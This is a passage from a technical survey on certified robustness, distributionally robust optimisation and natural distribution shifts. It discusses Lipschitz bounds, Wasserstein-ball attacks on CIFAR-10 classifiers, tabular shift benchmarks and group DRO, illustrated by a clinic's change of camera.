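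The skip connections in these models average each block's input and output with weights (N − 1)/N and 1/N, where N is the number of layers. If every block has Lipschitz constant 1, the network's bound stays at 1 at any depth, whereas ordinary skip connections would double it at each layer. But a block with two weight matrices of norm 16 can have a constant as large as 256. With 24 such blocks, the bound is (23/24 + 256/24)^24 ≈ 4 × 10^25, even with averaging. The bound for attention also grows with the size of the activations, and larger weights let the activations grow from layer to layer.

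The true constant may be far below 10^264. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. This suggests that the model operates far from the worst case, but the size of an activation doesn't show how quickly it changes with the input. Until someone proves a smaller bound, a certificate has to divide the margin by 10^264. Scaling down the scores doesn't help, because it shrinks the margin by the same factor as the bound.

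The norm also matters for these models. It is the largest root-mean-square size of any token's vector, and the input vectors have size at most 1, so replacing one token or all of them moves a text by at most 2. With a bound of 10, either change can move the output scores by up to 20, so even the certified model's bound cannot distinguish a corrected typo from a different document. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method that measures distance by the number of edits instead. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

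### From certified radii to a change of camera

The new camera from the earlier sections raises every pixel value by 0.1. If no value reaches the upper limit, this moves a 32 × 32 pixel colour image a Euclidean distance of about 5.5 and a 224 × 224 pixel one about 39. The last column of the table gives the uniform brightening that moves an image a distance equal to each certified radius, measured in steps on the 256-level scale of ordinary image files.

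| Image size | Distance moved by the new camera | Certified radius | Brightening that uses up the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 × 3 | 5.5 | 0.141 | 0.65 steps |
| 32 × 32 × 3 | 5.5 | 0.424 | 1.95 steps |
| 224 × 224 × 3 | 39 | 0.141 | 0.09 steps |
| 224 × 224 × 3 | 39 | 1 | 0.66 steps |

The new camera brightens the images by 25.5 steps. Even the most favourable row falls short by a factor of 13.

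These networks may still classify the brighter images correctly. A certificate covers perturbations in every direction, including those an attacker would choose, and brightening is only one direction. A network that first subtracts each image's average pixel value would give the same answer after any uniform brightening. The subtraction is 1-Lipschitz and does not require larger certified radii for other perturbations.

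Certified radii probably cannot be made large enough to cover changes as large as the new camera's in every direction. If a classifier assigns two images to different classes, their certified radii cannot add up to more than the distance between them. Certifying every small image at a radius of 5.5 would therefore require any two with different predicted classes to be at least 11 apart.

Randomised smoothing has a similar limit. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. This gives a certificate for any underlying network, though the certificate holds only with high probability. If the winning class receives 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the certified radius is 1.28 times the standard deviation of the noise. A radius of 39 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 30 in every pixel, where the full range from black to white is 1.

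Certified accuracy also gives a bound on the zero–one error over a W1 ball. With fixed labels, the adversary first moves the examples nearest to the decision boundary. The certified radii are lower bounds on the distances to the boundary, so replacing the distances with the radii gives an upper bound on the error. For the CIFAR-10 model with 512 million parameters, 18.3% of the test images are misclassified or lack a certified radius of 0.141, and we count them all as errors. Another 13.1% are certified at 0.141 but not at 0.282, and moving them all across the boundary uses at least 0.131 × 0.141 ≈ 0.018 of the W1 radius.

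The error is at most 31.4% for a W1 radius of 0.018 and at most 44.2% for a radius of 0.055. The bound reaches 100% at a radius of 0.29, but the distribution of brightened images is at a W1 distance of 5.5.

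## Controlled tests: distribution shifts built inside a known ball

In a controlled test, the experimenter fixes the ball and searches it for the distribution on which a trained model does worst, so the shift is known to lie in the ball. The search can miss the worst distribution because a network's loss has many local peaks. Finding a bad distribution therefore proves only that the worst case is at least that bad. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) describes a setting in which the search provably succeeds, but it covers only small radii.

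### A fixed price for moving the data

Sinha and colleagues fix the price of moving an example and let the radius follow from it. With squared Euclidean distance and fixed labels, they minimise

E[φ_γ(Z)], where φ_γ(Z) = sup_z ( ℓ(z) − γ‖z − Z‖² ).

The number γ has the role that λ had in the dual problem, except that training no longer optimises over it.

A large γ makes the inner problem easy to solve. Suppose the slope of the loss changes by at most B per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most B, while the penalty γ‖z − Z‖² curves upwards at a rate of 2γ in every direction. If 2γ exceeds B, the loss minus the penalty is strictly concave and has a single peak, which gradient ascent can reach from the original example. A ReLU network has kinks where the slope jumps, so no finite B exists, and Sinha and colleagues prove that the inner problem is NP-hard for such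 networks. They therefore use exponential linear units, which replace the kink with a smooth curve. Each training step draws an example, moves it by 15 steps of gradient ascent and then updates the weights at the moved example. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM.

By weak duality, for every radius r,

worst-case risk over the W2 ball of radius r ≤ γr² + E[φ_γ(Z)].

The right-hand side is the certificate. It is exact when r² equals the average squared distance that the adversary moves the examples under penalty γ. In the logistic example with weights (3, 4), margin 2 and loss 0.127, the curvature of the loss is at most 25/4, so any γ above 3.125 is large enough. At γ = 5 the adversary moves the example 0.086 units and φ_γ is 0.152. For r = 0.1 the certificate is 0.05 + 0.152 = 0.202, and the true worst case is 0.201. For r = 0.5, which is far from the radius at which the certificate is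 exact, the certificate is 1.40 and the true worst case is 0.97, so the certificate is still valid but loose.

This form of DRO is close to a gradient penalty. If we replace the loss near an example by its tangent plane, the worst-case perturbation has length ‖∇ℓ‖/(2γ) and raises the penalised objective by ‖∇ℓ‖²/(4γ). For large γ, training therefore minimises roughly the average loss plus 1/(4γ) times the mean squared gradient norm at the data.

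The certificate above holds for the ball around a sample. To extend it to the ball around the source distribution, Sinha and colleagues add a sampling term that depends on the complexity of the model class. They concede that this term may be too large for security-critical use, and their plots of the certificate omit it. A modeller can instead apply the certificate to a set of test examples. This needs no sampling term but covers only distributions near those examples.

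### Tests on synthetic data and handwritten digits

The first test used normally distributed points in the plane, labelled by whether they lay inside or outside a circle, with an empty band between the classes. About 70% of the points were inside. The most harmful shift pushes inner points outwards across the boundary, so a robust classifier should place its boundary further out than ERM does. A small network trained with γ = 2 did this. Its boundary was nearly symmetric with exponential linear units but stayed lopsided with ReLUs, for which the guarantee fails. The certificate was almost tight near the radius achieved in training.

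The second test used MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network with γ ≈ 0.37. At this value, the inner problem was concave for 98% of the training images. Sinha and colleagues compared the network with networks trained by ERM and by three kinds of adversarial training, each set to the radius their own method had achieved. All the networks classified at least 99% of the unperturbed test images correctly. Under iterated gradient attacks, the DRO network made the fewest errors, whether the attack limited Euclidean distance or the largest change in any pixel.

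They also measured how far an adversary with a fixed penalty on movement shifted the test images. This distance is roughly proportional to the slope of the loss, by the tangent-plane argument. The average squared distance differed by orders of magnitude between the training methods and was smallest for DRO. So DRO training flattened the loss around the test images, as expected from the approximate gradient penalty.

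The penalty γ also limits the radius. The adversary moves an image only if the loss rises by at least γ times the squared distance. Brightening every pixel of a digit by 0.1 moves it 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 units, so with γ = 0.37, a covered radius of 2.8 would require the average loss to rise by at least 0.37 × 7.84 ≈ 2.9. For comparison, a network that assigns equal probability to all ten digits has a loss of only 2.3. If the worst distribution raises the average loss by 0.1, the radius is at most 0.52, equivalent to brightening every pixel by about five steps on the 256-level scale.

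Lowering the penalty γ extends the radius but weakens the guarantee. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ, the inner problem was no longer concave for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between the training methods became less clear. They also compared DRO with networks trained against attacks that limit the largest pixel change. DRO did better under imperceptible attacks but worse under large ones. They say that at large radii their method is a heuristic like the others.

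### Smooth kernel classifiers

Cranko and colleagues tested 100 random sums of Gaussian bumps and found that adversarial risk and Lipschitz-penalised risk nearly coincided for them. They drew each bump's weight uniformly between −2 and 2 and set its width σ to the median distance between pairs of MNIST images.

That choice of width helps explain the small gap. A Gaussian bump exp(−d²/(2σ²)) is steepest at distance d = σ from its centre, and its slope stays within 5% of the maximum between 0.8σ and 1.2σ. With σ equal to the median distance, many images lie where many of the bumps are close to their steepest. A perturbation much shorter than σ also hardly changes the slope. The local slope at the data, which governs adversarial risk, can therefore be close to the global Lipschitz constant, which governs the penalty.

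Trained deep networks have neither property. Their loss is nearly flat at most training images but can be very steep over short distances, as in the 56-layer network of the previous section. The same plot for these networks would also have to use a much larger upper bound instead of the exact penalty.

The same paper trains kernel classifiers under a Lipschitz constraint. Checking the slope at random points would take exponentially many points as the dimension grows. For kernels that are products over the input coordinates, such as the Gaussian kernel, Cranko and colleagues bound the slope by the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that they can estimate from samples. The number of samples needed for accuracy ε grows roughly as 1/ε² and only logarithmically with the dimension. In the experiments, they replaced random sampling with a local search for the input where the slope is steepest, which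 needed about a tenth as many points but has no such guarantee.

The experiments compared kernel classifiers with Parseval networks, which had three hidden layers of 1,024 units and whose layers are kept roughly orthogonal. Every model had a Lipschitz limit of 100 for Euclidean distance or 1,000 for the largest change in any input value. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10. The attacks took 100 gradient steps within Euclidean radii of 1 to 6 or largest changes of 0.1 to 0.6. The Gaussian-kernel classifier was more accurate under attack than the Parseval networks on all three datasets, while a classifier with a different kernel only matched the Parseval network with ReLUs.

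Since all the models had the same limit, the limit alone can't explain the differences in robustness. It doesn't certify the results either, because a Lipschitz constant of 100 allows the loss to rise by 100 at radius 1. The evidence comes from attacks, and Cranko and colleagues checked that these were not failing for technical reasons. Larger perturbations succeeded more often, and at radius 8 the attack turned each of ten random digits into every other digit. For CIFAR-10, they perturbed 512 features computed by another network instead of the pixels, so converting those radii into changes to an image requires knowing that network's Lipschitz constant.

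### Spreading the budget unevenly over images

Most published robustness tests move each image by at most r, which corresponds to a W∞ ball. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) also used a W2 ball, which limits only the root-mean-square distance to r. The adversary can then move images near the decision boundary by less than r and those further away by more. They tested 60 networks for largest-change attacks and 20 for Euclidean attacks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks, using the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

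| Distance and radius | Average accuracy, equal budget (W∞) | Average accuracy, spread budget (W2) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change, 8/255 | 57.66% | 45.46% |
| Euclidean, 1/2 | 75.78% | 61.69% |

The equal-budget and spread-budget tests can also rank networks differently. Two large networks classified 66.6% and 66.1% of the images correctly when each image could change by 8/255. With a spread budget, the first fell to 48.0% and the second to 59.3%. The equal-budget result depends only on how many images lie within r of the boundary, whereas the spread-budget result also depends on how far the other images are from it. Some of the difference may come from the attack, which may have come closer to the worst case for one network than for the other.

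The attack is in fact far from the worst case, and the paper's own equal-budget results are enough to show it. One of its networks, a ResNet-18, has the following accuracies for largest-change perturbations:

| Radius | Equal budget | Spread budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.59% | 84.59% |
| 2/255 | 79.25% | 73.87% |
| 4/255 | 72.74% | 64.73% |
| 8/255 | 55.54% | 46.58% |

The equal-budget column implies that an adversary can flip 5.34% of the images by moving each at most 2/255, another 6.51% by moving each at most 4/255, and another 17.20% by moving each at most 8/255. In units of 1/255, the mean squared distance is then at most 0.0534 × 4 + 0.0651 × 16 + 0.1720 × 64 ≈ 12.3, which gives a W2 radius of at most about 3.5. A spread budget of 4/255 is therefore enough to lower accuracy to 55.54%, although the attack lowered it only to 64.73%. At a radius of 8/255, the adversary could make the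 same moves and still move another 30% of the images by about 13/255 each.

Le and colleagues built an attack that exploits this. For each image, it searches for the nearest misclassified point, then uses a linear program to set how much of the image's mass to move there. On the same ResNet-18, the attack reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 25.19%, compared with 46.71% when they ran the 2023 attack. Applying the linear program to points from the 2023 attack, including some from a larger budget, gave 31.42%, so much of the improvement came from the allocation.

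The next table shows the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks produced for one ResNet-18 on each dataset. Distance is the largest change to any pixel. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Radius | No attack | W∞ | W2 | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

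Under the new attack, ten CIFAR-10 networks averaged 29.52% accuracy in the W2 ball and 17.97% in the W1 ball. A better search could lower these figures.

The CIFAR-10 network in the table has a worst-case error of at least 87% over the W1 ball, but an error of 44% under the best pointwise attack. For trained networks and zero–one error, resistance to pointwise attacks is therefore weak evidence about the W1 worst case. Cranko and colleagues plotted a different loss, but the gap here shows that the near-equality they found for random kernel classifiers does not hold in every setting.

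### How far the first-order estimate reaches

Bai and colleagues also used the first-order expansion of the worst-case loss, in which the penalty is r times an average slope, to estimate worst-case accuracy without running an attack. Suppose a network classifies 90% of images correctly, with an average loss of 0.3 on those and 2.0 on the rest, so its overall average loss is 0.47. If the worst-case loss over the ball is 0.81, the average has risen by 0.34. When an image goes from right to wrong, its loss rises by about 1.7, so at most about 20% of the images can have changed, and worst-case accuracy is at least about 70%. This assumes that the average loss within each group hardly changes, which is plausible only for a small radius.

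The estimate takes 0.2 to 1.5 seconds per 100 images, depending on the architecture, whereas AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, takes about 3 to 40 minutes. Bai and colleagues found the estimate reliable at small radii. At a radius of 8/255, however, the loss of most networks no longer grew linearly with the radius, so the estimate understated the worst-case loss. For some networks, the supposed lower bound on accuracy was higher than the accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

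For W2 balls, which allow more harmful shifts at the same radius, they tested the accuracy estimate at radii of at most 1/255 when distance is the largest change to any pixel value, and at most 1/16 when it is Euclidean. They could extend the estimate's range by using 5 or 50 attack steps, instead of a single slope, to estimate the worst-case loss, which takes about 5 or 50 times as long. The first-order penalty therefore describes these networks fairly well only at radii well below those that robustness benchmarks normally use.

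### Raising the loss and causing errors

Maximising cross-entropy is a poor way for an adversary to cause errors. When Bai and colleagues let the W2 adversary maximise it at 8/255, average accuracy was 61.32%, higher than the 57.66% of the equal-budget test, even though the W2 ball contains the W∞ ball. Cross-entropy is often steep at images the network already gets wrong, so the adversary uses budget to raise a loss that is already high. The 45.46% in the table came from a loss that excludes images once the network misclassifies them.

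The same mismatch can affect comparisons between models, as the theorems of Le and colleagues predict. They compared a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other networks on the full test set, computing each network's worst-case error and worst-case cross-entropy over the same candidate distributions. One of the eight had higher worst-case accuracy than the ResNet-18 but also higher worst-case cross-entropy, for each of the W1, W2 and W∞ balls.

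They produced more extreme reversals by using a single test image as the whole reference distribution. On such an image, one network classified every candidate point correctly and the other misclassified them all, yet the second had the lower cross-entropy. This can easily happen with ten classes. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classifies the image correctly with a loss of 1.20. A network that gives the correct class 0.45 and a single rival 0.55 misclassifies it with a loss of only 0.80. Cross-entropy is therefore most likely to be misleading for networks that spread probability over many classes.

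These experiments evaluate networks that are already trained, so they do not test whether training on worst-case cross-entropy lowers worst-case error. On MNIST, networks trained with Sinha and colleagues' method made fewer errors under attack than networks trained with ERM. A surrogate loss can therefore be useful for training but unreliable for choosing between two robust networks, so the final comparison should use worst-case error.

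### Comparing the penalty with DRO training

If DRO and Lipschitz regularisation were interchangeable for deep networks, networks with the same architecture and the same accuracy on unperturbed images should have similar worst-case errors whichever method trained them. None of the experiments above makes this comparison. Sinha and colleagues compare DRO with ERM and adversarial training, Cranko and colleagues compare Lipschitz-constrained models with one another, and the two CIFAR-10 papers evaluate networks that other people trained.

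Bai and colleagues propose two training methods based on the first-order expansion but do not test them. One adds r times the average slope to the loss, and the other moves the training images along the worst first-order direction. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) develops training methods from the same sensitivity analysis by Bartl and colleagues.

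The theory suggests that if DRO over a W2 ball and a gradient penalty differed greatly at small radii in a matched comparison, the likely reason would be that optimisation had failed. At larger radii, DRO should do better than the gradient penalty if its inner search works. The comparison would need attacks like those Le and colleagues use, because equal-budget attacks could hide a difference between the methods.

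### From a tested ball to a new camera

The clinic's new camera moves each image by 25.5/255, measured by the largest change in any pixel. This is about three times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 tests. In Euclidean distance, the camera moves small colour images by 5.5, which is eleven times the tested radius of 1/2. The tests therefore do not cover this change of camera, even though accuracy collapses on some distributions inside the balls they test.

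Even when a milder shift lies inside the ball, the test may not be informative about it. If only one image in ten comes from the new camera, the W1 distance is 2.55/255, well within the tested radius of 8/255. Accuracy can then fall by at most 10 percentage points, because nine images in ten are unchanged, whereas the worst distribution in the tested W1 ball lowers the ResNet-18's accuracy by at least 71 points. The clinic therefore learns much less from knowing that the shift lies in the ball than from knowing which images it changes.

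Training against small perturbations may also help with shifts whose size nobody has measured. In a separate experiment, Sinha and colleagues used their method to train a simple controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the physics. In the original environment, the ordinary and robust controllers both kept the pole up for about 400 steps, the maximum.

| Change to the environment | Ordinary controller | Robust controller |
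|---|---|---|
| Pole twice as heavy | 150 steps | 334 steps |
| Pole half as long | 245 steps | 400 steps |
| Gravity five times as strong | 190 steps | 399 steps |

The controller was a table of values, not a deep network. The radius of the ball in this problem depends on the controller's behaviour, and the study did not measure how far the changes in physics moved the distribution of states. The certificate therefore does not explain the improvement. Applying it to a real shift would first require measuring that shift using the distance that defines the ball.

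## Natural distribution shifts: do smoother or worst-case-trained models fail less?

Natural shifts are changes in data that nobody designed, such as those caused by a new hospital, region, year or camera. Researchers study them by training models in one setting and testing them in another, usually without knowing how much the two distributions differ. In most of these tests, models trained against a worst case have done about as well as ordinary models with the same accuracy in the training setting. Worst-case training has helped more with shifts that resemble pixel noise and with changes in the mix of known subgroups.

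### The early benchmarks

Robust training often lowers source accuracy, and that alone can shrink the drop in accuracy under a shift. A classifier that guesses at random, for example, has no drop. In 2020 Taori and colleagues therefore plotted target accuracy against source accuracy for ordinary ImageNet classifiers and fitted a line. They called the amount by which a model lies above this line its effective robustness. If ordinary models with 70% source accuracy reach 58% on the target, an adversarially trained model with the same source accuracy that reaches 59% has an effective robustness of one point.

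Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions, including artificial corruptions, attacks, video frames and newly collected photographs. Little or no robustness to the artificial changes carried over to the natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases, though accuracy still dropped a lot. OpenAI's CLIP (2021), trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, later showed much higher effective robustness, and Fang and colleagues (2022) traced the gain mainly to the diversity of the training images.

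Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) studied domain generalisation, where a model is trained on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested on a new one, such as sketches. They reran published methods, including group DRO, on seven image datasets with equal tuning. None beat ERM by more than one point on average. Cha and colleagues (2021) later improved on ERM by averaging a network's weights along the training run. They designed their method to find a region where the loss is flat in the weights, which is a different property from a small Lipschitz constant in the input.

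WILDS, a 2021 benchmark by Koh and colleagues, contains ten real-world shifts, including new hospitals, new wildlife cameras and later satellite images. ERM's accuracy fell from about 93% to about 70% on tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data, where group DRO reached about 68%. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the two-point difference is not evidence that group DRO was worse. A 2022 extension of WILDS added unlabelled target images, but methods that used them also had limited success.

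### Noise, haze and changes of content

A network that adversarial training has made flat enough to resist small worst-case perturbations can also resist much larger random noise. Suppose a linear score w·x has Lipschitz constant ‖w‖ = 1, and we add independent noise with standard deviation 0.05 to all 3,072 values of a small colour image. The image moves about 0.05 × √3072 ≈ 2.8 units, more than five times the usual adversarial test radius of 1/2. But the noise mostly cancels in the weighted sum, so the score changes by only about 0.05.

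Fog doesn't cancel in this way, because it changes neighbouring pixels together. In 2019 Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy images but reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. They attribute this to adversarial training shifting a network's reliance from fine detail to broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb more. An average over both kinds of corruption can therefore hide a gain on one and a loss on the other.

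Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 706 robust image classifiers under 23 dataset shifts in their benchmark, OODRobustBench. Accuracy under attack fell sharply under the shifts, but models with higher accuracy under attack on the source data also tended to have higher accuracy under attack on the shifted data, in a roughly linear relationship. Adversarial training thus keeps some of its protection against attacks when the images change, but these results don't show whether it reduces ordinary errors on shifted images.

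Low clean accuracy is the main obstacle to comparing 1-Lipschitz networks fairly with ordinary ones. The largest LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of unperturbed ImageNet photographs correctly, while strong ordinary networks exceed 80%. Even if LipNeXt lost no accuracy on new photographs, one of those ordinary networks could lose more than 20 points and still match it. We can't infer how LipNeXt would perform under natural shifts from its certified accuracy on source images.

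Smoothing has also shown promise outside images. Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, treat a domain shift as a disturbance added to the input sequence of a recurrent network, which updates an internal state at each step. They approximate the trained network by a linear system and compute its H∞ norm, the largest factor by which the system can amplify a disturbance. For a linear system, this is a Lipschitz constant for whole sequences. They then modify the network, without retraining it, to reduce the effect of disturbances, and report lower error under shift on practical time-series tasks. Because the norm is computed for the linear approximation, it gives a guarantee for the original network only if the approximation error is small.

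### A classifier that relies on the background

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the source but not in the target. Suppose a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training photographs show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. In these 224 by 224 colour photographs, water and land backgrounds differ by 0.2 in each of 120,000 pixel values, while the two kinds of bird differ by 0.2 in only 3,000 values around the beak and feet. Changing the background moves an image a Euclidean distance of 0.2 × √120,000 ≈ 69, while changing the bird moves it only 0.2 × √3,000 ≈ 11.

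A linear score that uses only the background can have Lipschitz constant 1 and still place every image 35 units from the decision boundary. No perturbation smaller than 35 units can change a prediction, so the classifier is extremely robust by the standards of certified networks. But if the target distribution shows birds against random backgrounds, the classifier's error rises from 5% to 50%. The certificate is still valid, because a new background moves an image 69 units, which is beyond the certified distance.

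A Lipschitz penalty can even favour the background. Consider two linear classifiers, one using only the bird and the other only the background, each with a weight of size a to be learned. Let d be the distance from the images to the boundary, and u the share of training images on the wrong side. With m = a·d, the average logistic loss plus the penalty r·a is

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (u + r/d)·m,

because an image on the wrong side has loss log(1 + e^m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) + m. For every positive m, the objective is lower for the classifier with the smaller value of u + r/d. This value is r/5.5 for the bird and 0.05 + r/34.6 for the background, so training selects the background once r exceeds about 0.33.

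By the theorem for convex losses, DRO over the W1 ball also favours the background when labels are fixed and pixel values have no limits. The background is spread over many pixels, so a gentle slope is enough to produce a large margin. A radius of 0.33 is the distance an image moves when every pixel brightens by about a fifth of one step on the 256-level scale.

If the shortcut is faint, the penalty has the opposite effect. Suppose a camera adds a pattern of ±0.001 to every pixel value, and the sign matches the label in all the training images, while the bird feature points to the wrong label in 2% of them. ERM uses the pattern because it gives no training errors. But the pattern places images only 0.39 units from the boundary, so using it requires a steep score, and the penalised solution switches to the bird feature once r exceeds about 0.008. Whether smoothing helps therefore depends on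 how large the shortcut is in the chosen norm.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) proved that adversarial training under Euclidean distance increases reliance on spurious features in linear regression. They also tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five datasets and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinarily trained ones. Adversarial training can therefore do harm beyond reducing accuracy on the source distribution when a shift changes how spurious features relate to the label.

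### Five tabular datasets and 22 methods

Researchers can look more closely at why models fail by using tables of census or traffic records, because they can compare people or journeys with the same recorded features across places. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested 22 methods on five such datasets, training more than 86,000 configurations. Three of the datasets come from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, and are used to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000, moved home in the past year, or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict the severity of road accidents and whether a taxi ride lasts at least 30 minutes.

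To find the causes of a drop in accuracy, they use the method of Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. It compares source and target on a shared distribution of inputs, whose density is proportional to p·q/(p + q), where p and q are the input densities in the source and the target. Inputs that are common in both places get the most weight. The change in error then has three parts:

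1. the change from source inputs to shared inputs, with source labels;
2. the change from source labels to target labels, on the shared inputs;
3. the change from shared inputs to target inputs, with target labels.

The middle part measures concept shift and the other two measure covariate shift. For example, suppose 80% of the source is young and 80% of the target is old. Under the source labels, a model's error is 10% for the young and 20% for the old. Under the target labels, it is 15% for the young and 25% for the old. The model's total error rises from 12% on the source to 23% on the target. On the shared distribution, which is half young and half old, the error is 15% under the source labels and 20% under the target labels. The three parts are therefore 3, 5 and 3 points, and concept shift accounts for 5 of the 11.

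In practice, the density ratio comes from a classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. The method requires the two sets of inputs to overlap, so it would not work directly on the clinic's raw images if every image from the new camera differed from every image from the old one.

The next table shows the seven main settings. The drop is for the best configuration of XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees. R² is the share of variation in target accuracy across all methods and configurations that a linear fit on source accuracy explains.

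| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy | Share from concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moved home | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxi rides | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
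| Public insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income | mostly younger to mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

Liu and colleagues built the last setting by resampling Californians, because natural shifts with little concept shift were rare in their data. Concept shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the 169 source–target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, though their introduction gives the share as 80%. These figures cover only pairs with large drops, so concept shift may be less common among milder changes.

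Source accuracy predicts target accuracy well in the two settings where covariate shift dominates and less well in the other five. Among those five, R² shows no clear trend with the share of concept shift. The taxi data have the largest share but also the highest R². The decomposition can indicate whether source accuracy is a reliable guide, but not precisely how reliable.

Many older comparisons involved milder concept shift, meaning smaller changes in the relationship between features and labels. Liu and colleagues measure concept shift by relative regret, the percentage by which the source-trained model's error on the target exceeds that of the best model trained on the target. If the source-trained model has an error of 20% and the best target-trained model has an error of 16%, relative regret is 25%. Relative regret was small in five comparisons between demographic groups in widely used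 datasets, so findings about robust training from such data may not apply to larger concept shifts.

### How DRO compared with ERM and tree ensembles

The benchmark includes five DRO methods, all applied to a fully connected neural network. One protects against high loss on the worst-off share of examples (conditional value-at-risk), and another against distributions in a ball defined by the χ² divergence, an f-divergence. Two more are versions of these that resist outliers, and the fifth is group DRO. The benchmark compares them with logistic regression, a support vector machine, three tree ensembles and the same network trained by ERM. Liu and colleagues tried 200 configurations per method for each source–target pair and selected the best on held-out source data.

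DRO was competitive for home moves, taxi rides and the shift in age, and did worse in the other four settings. Its results also varied widely with its configuration. The ranking of methods changed from one setting to the next. Tree ensembles had competitive target accuracy in six of the seven settings, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of other methods, so their advantage probably comes from fitting the source better.

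On the shift from California to Puerto Rico, choosing configurations by target accuracy markedly improved both DRO and the tree ensembles, while choosing them by performance on the worst source subgroup made little difference. This fits the theoretical result that source data cannot determine the radius.

None of the five methods uses a Wasserstein ball, so the benchmark does not directly test the link between DRO and Lipschitz regularisation. A W1 ball with fixed labels would exclude most of these shifts, because the same recorded features often have different labels in the target. An f-divergence ball can contain some concept shifts, since the adversary may give extra weight to people with unexpected labels. But such reweighting can leave the decisions unchanged, as explained earlier.

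Suppose 60% of graduates who speak English well have high incomes, compared with 30% of other graduates, and the data don't record language. In the source, 90% of graduates speak English well, so a model that predicts a high income for every graduate is right 57% of the time. In the target, only 20% do, so the same model is right 36% of the time. A KL ball of radius 0.09 around the source contains this target, but also a distribution in which about 77% of graduates have high incomes. Predicting "high" has a worst-case error of 64% and predicting "low" has one of 77%, so DRO predicts "high", as ERM does.

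If the data include language, a model can predict "high" only for people who speak English well, and its accuracy in the target is 68%. The rule linking language, education and income never changed in this example, so the apparent concept shift came from the missing language feature.

In the real data, the largest differences between California and Puerto Rico concerned college-educated people in jobs such as management, finance, law and education. Liu and colleagues guessed that language might matter and added English proficiency from the original survey. XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, and its drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Accuracy there improved for all 22 methods. Adding the same feature did not significantly improve accuracy when the target was South Dakota.

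They also tried adding 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico to the training data. Choosing these people from the group with the largest differences helped more than choosing them at random. Both interventions need information from the target, and finding the group requires target labels.

Li and colleagues cite a successor to this benchmark, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong, *Management Science*, 2026). It concludes that robust methods did no better overall than ordinary ones. The underlying model and how its settings were selected had more effect than the shape or radius of the ambiguity set. This supports the earlier suspicion that comparing a DRO neural network with an ERM tree ensemble mainly compares the two kinds of model.

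Other tabular benchmarks also show that no training method reliably removes the drop. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compared 19 types of model, including DRO and group DRO, on 15 tasks. Target accuracy rose roughly linearly with source accuracy, and the drop from source to target was strongly related to the change in label frequencies. The linear trend can be consistent with the low R² values above because tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so a line can fit well across tasks even if source accuracy ranks the models poorly within one task.

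*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found that restricting models to likely causes of the outcome did not improve accuracy in new domains. The paper attributes this to theoretical assumptions that such data are unlikely to meet. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine newer models pre-trained on many tables. All nine did worse under shift, by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the type of shift, and source performance remained related to target performance.

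### Group DRO

Group DRO reweights known subgroups instead of single examples. It minimises the highest average loss of any group, which is the worst-case risk over all mixtures of the groups. The bird example has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. A target in which all four are equally common lies about 31 units from the source in W1 distance with fixed labels, because 45% of the images need a new background, which moves each of them 69 units. Group DRO still covers this target because it is a mixture of the four groups.

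Group DRO also reverses the choice between the two bird classifiers. At r = 0.5, the penalised average loss is 0.306 for the bird classifier and 0.239 for the background classifier, so average training selects the background classifier. But on birds in unusual surroundings, the background classifier's loss is log(1 + e^m), which is at least 0.693. The bird classifier has the same loss in all four groups, so its penalised worst-group loss is still 0.306, and group DRO selects it.

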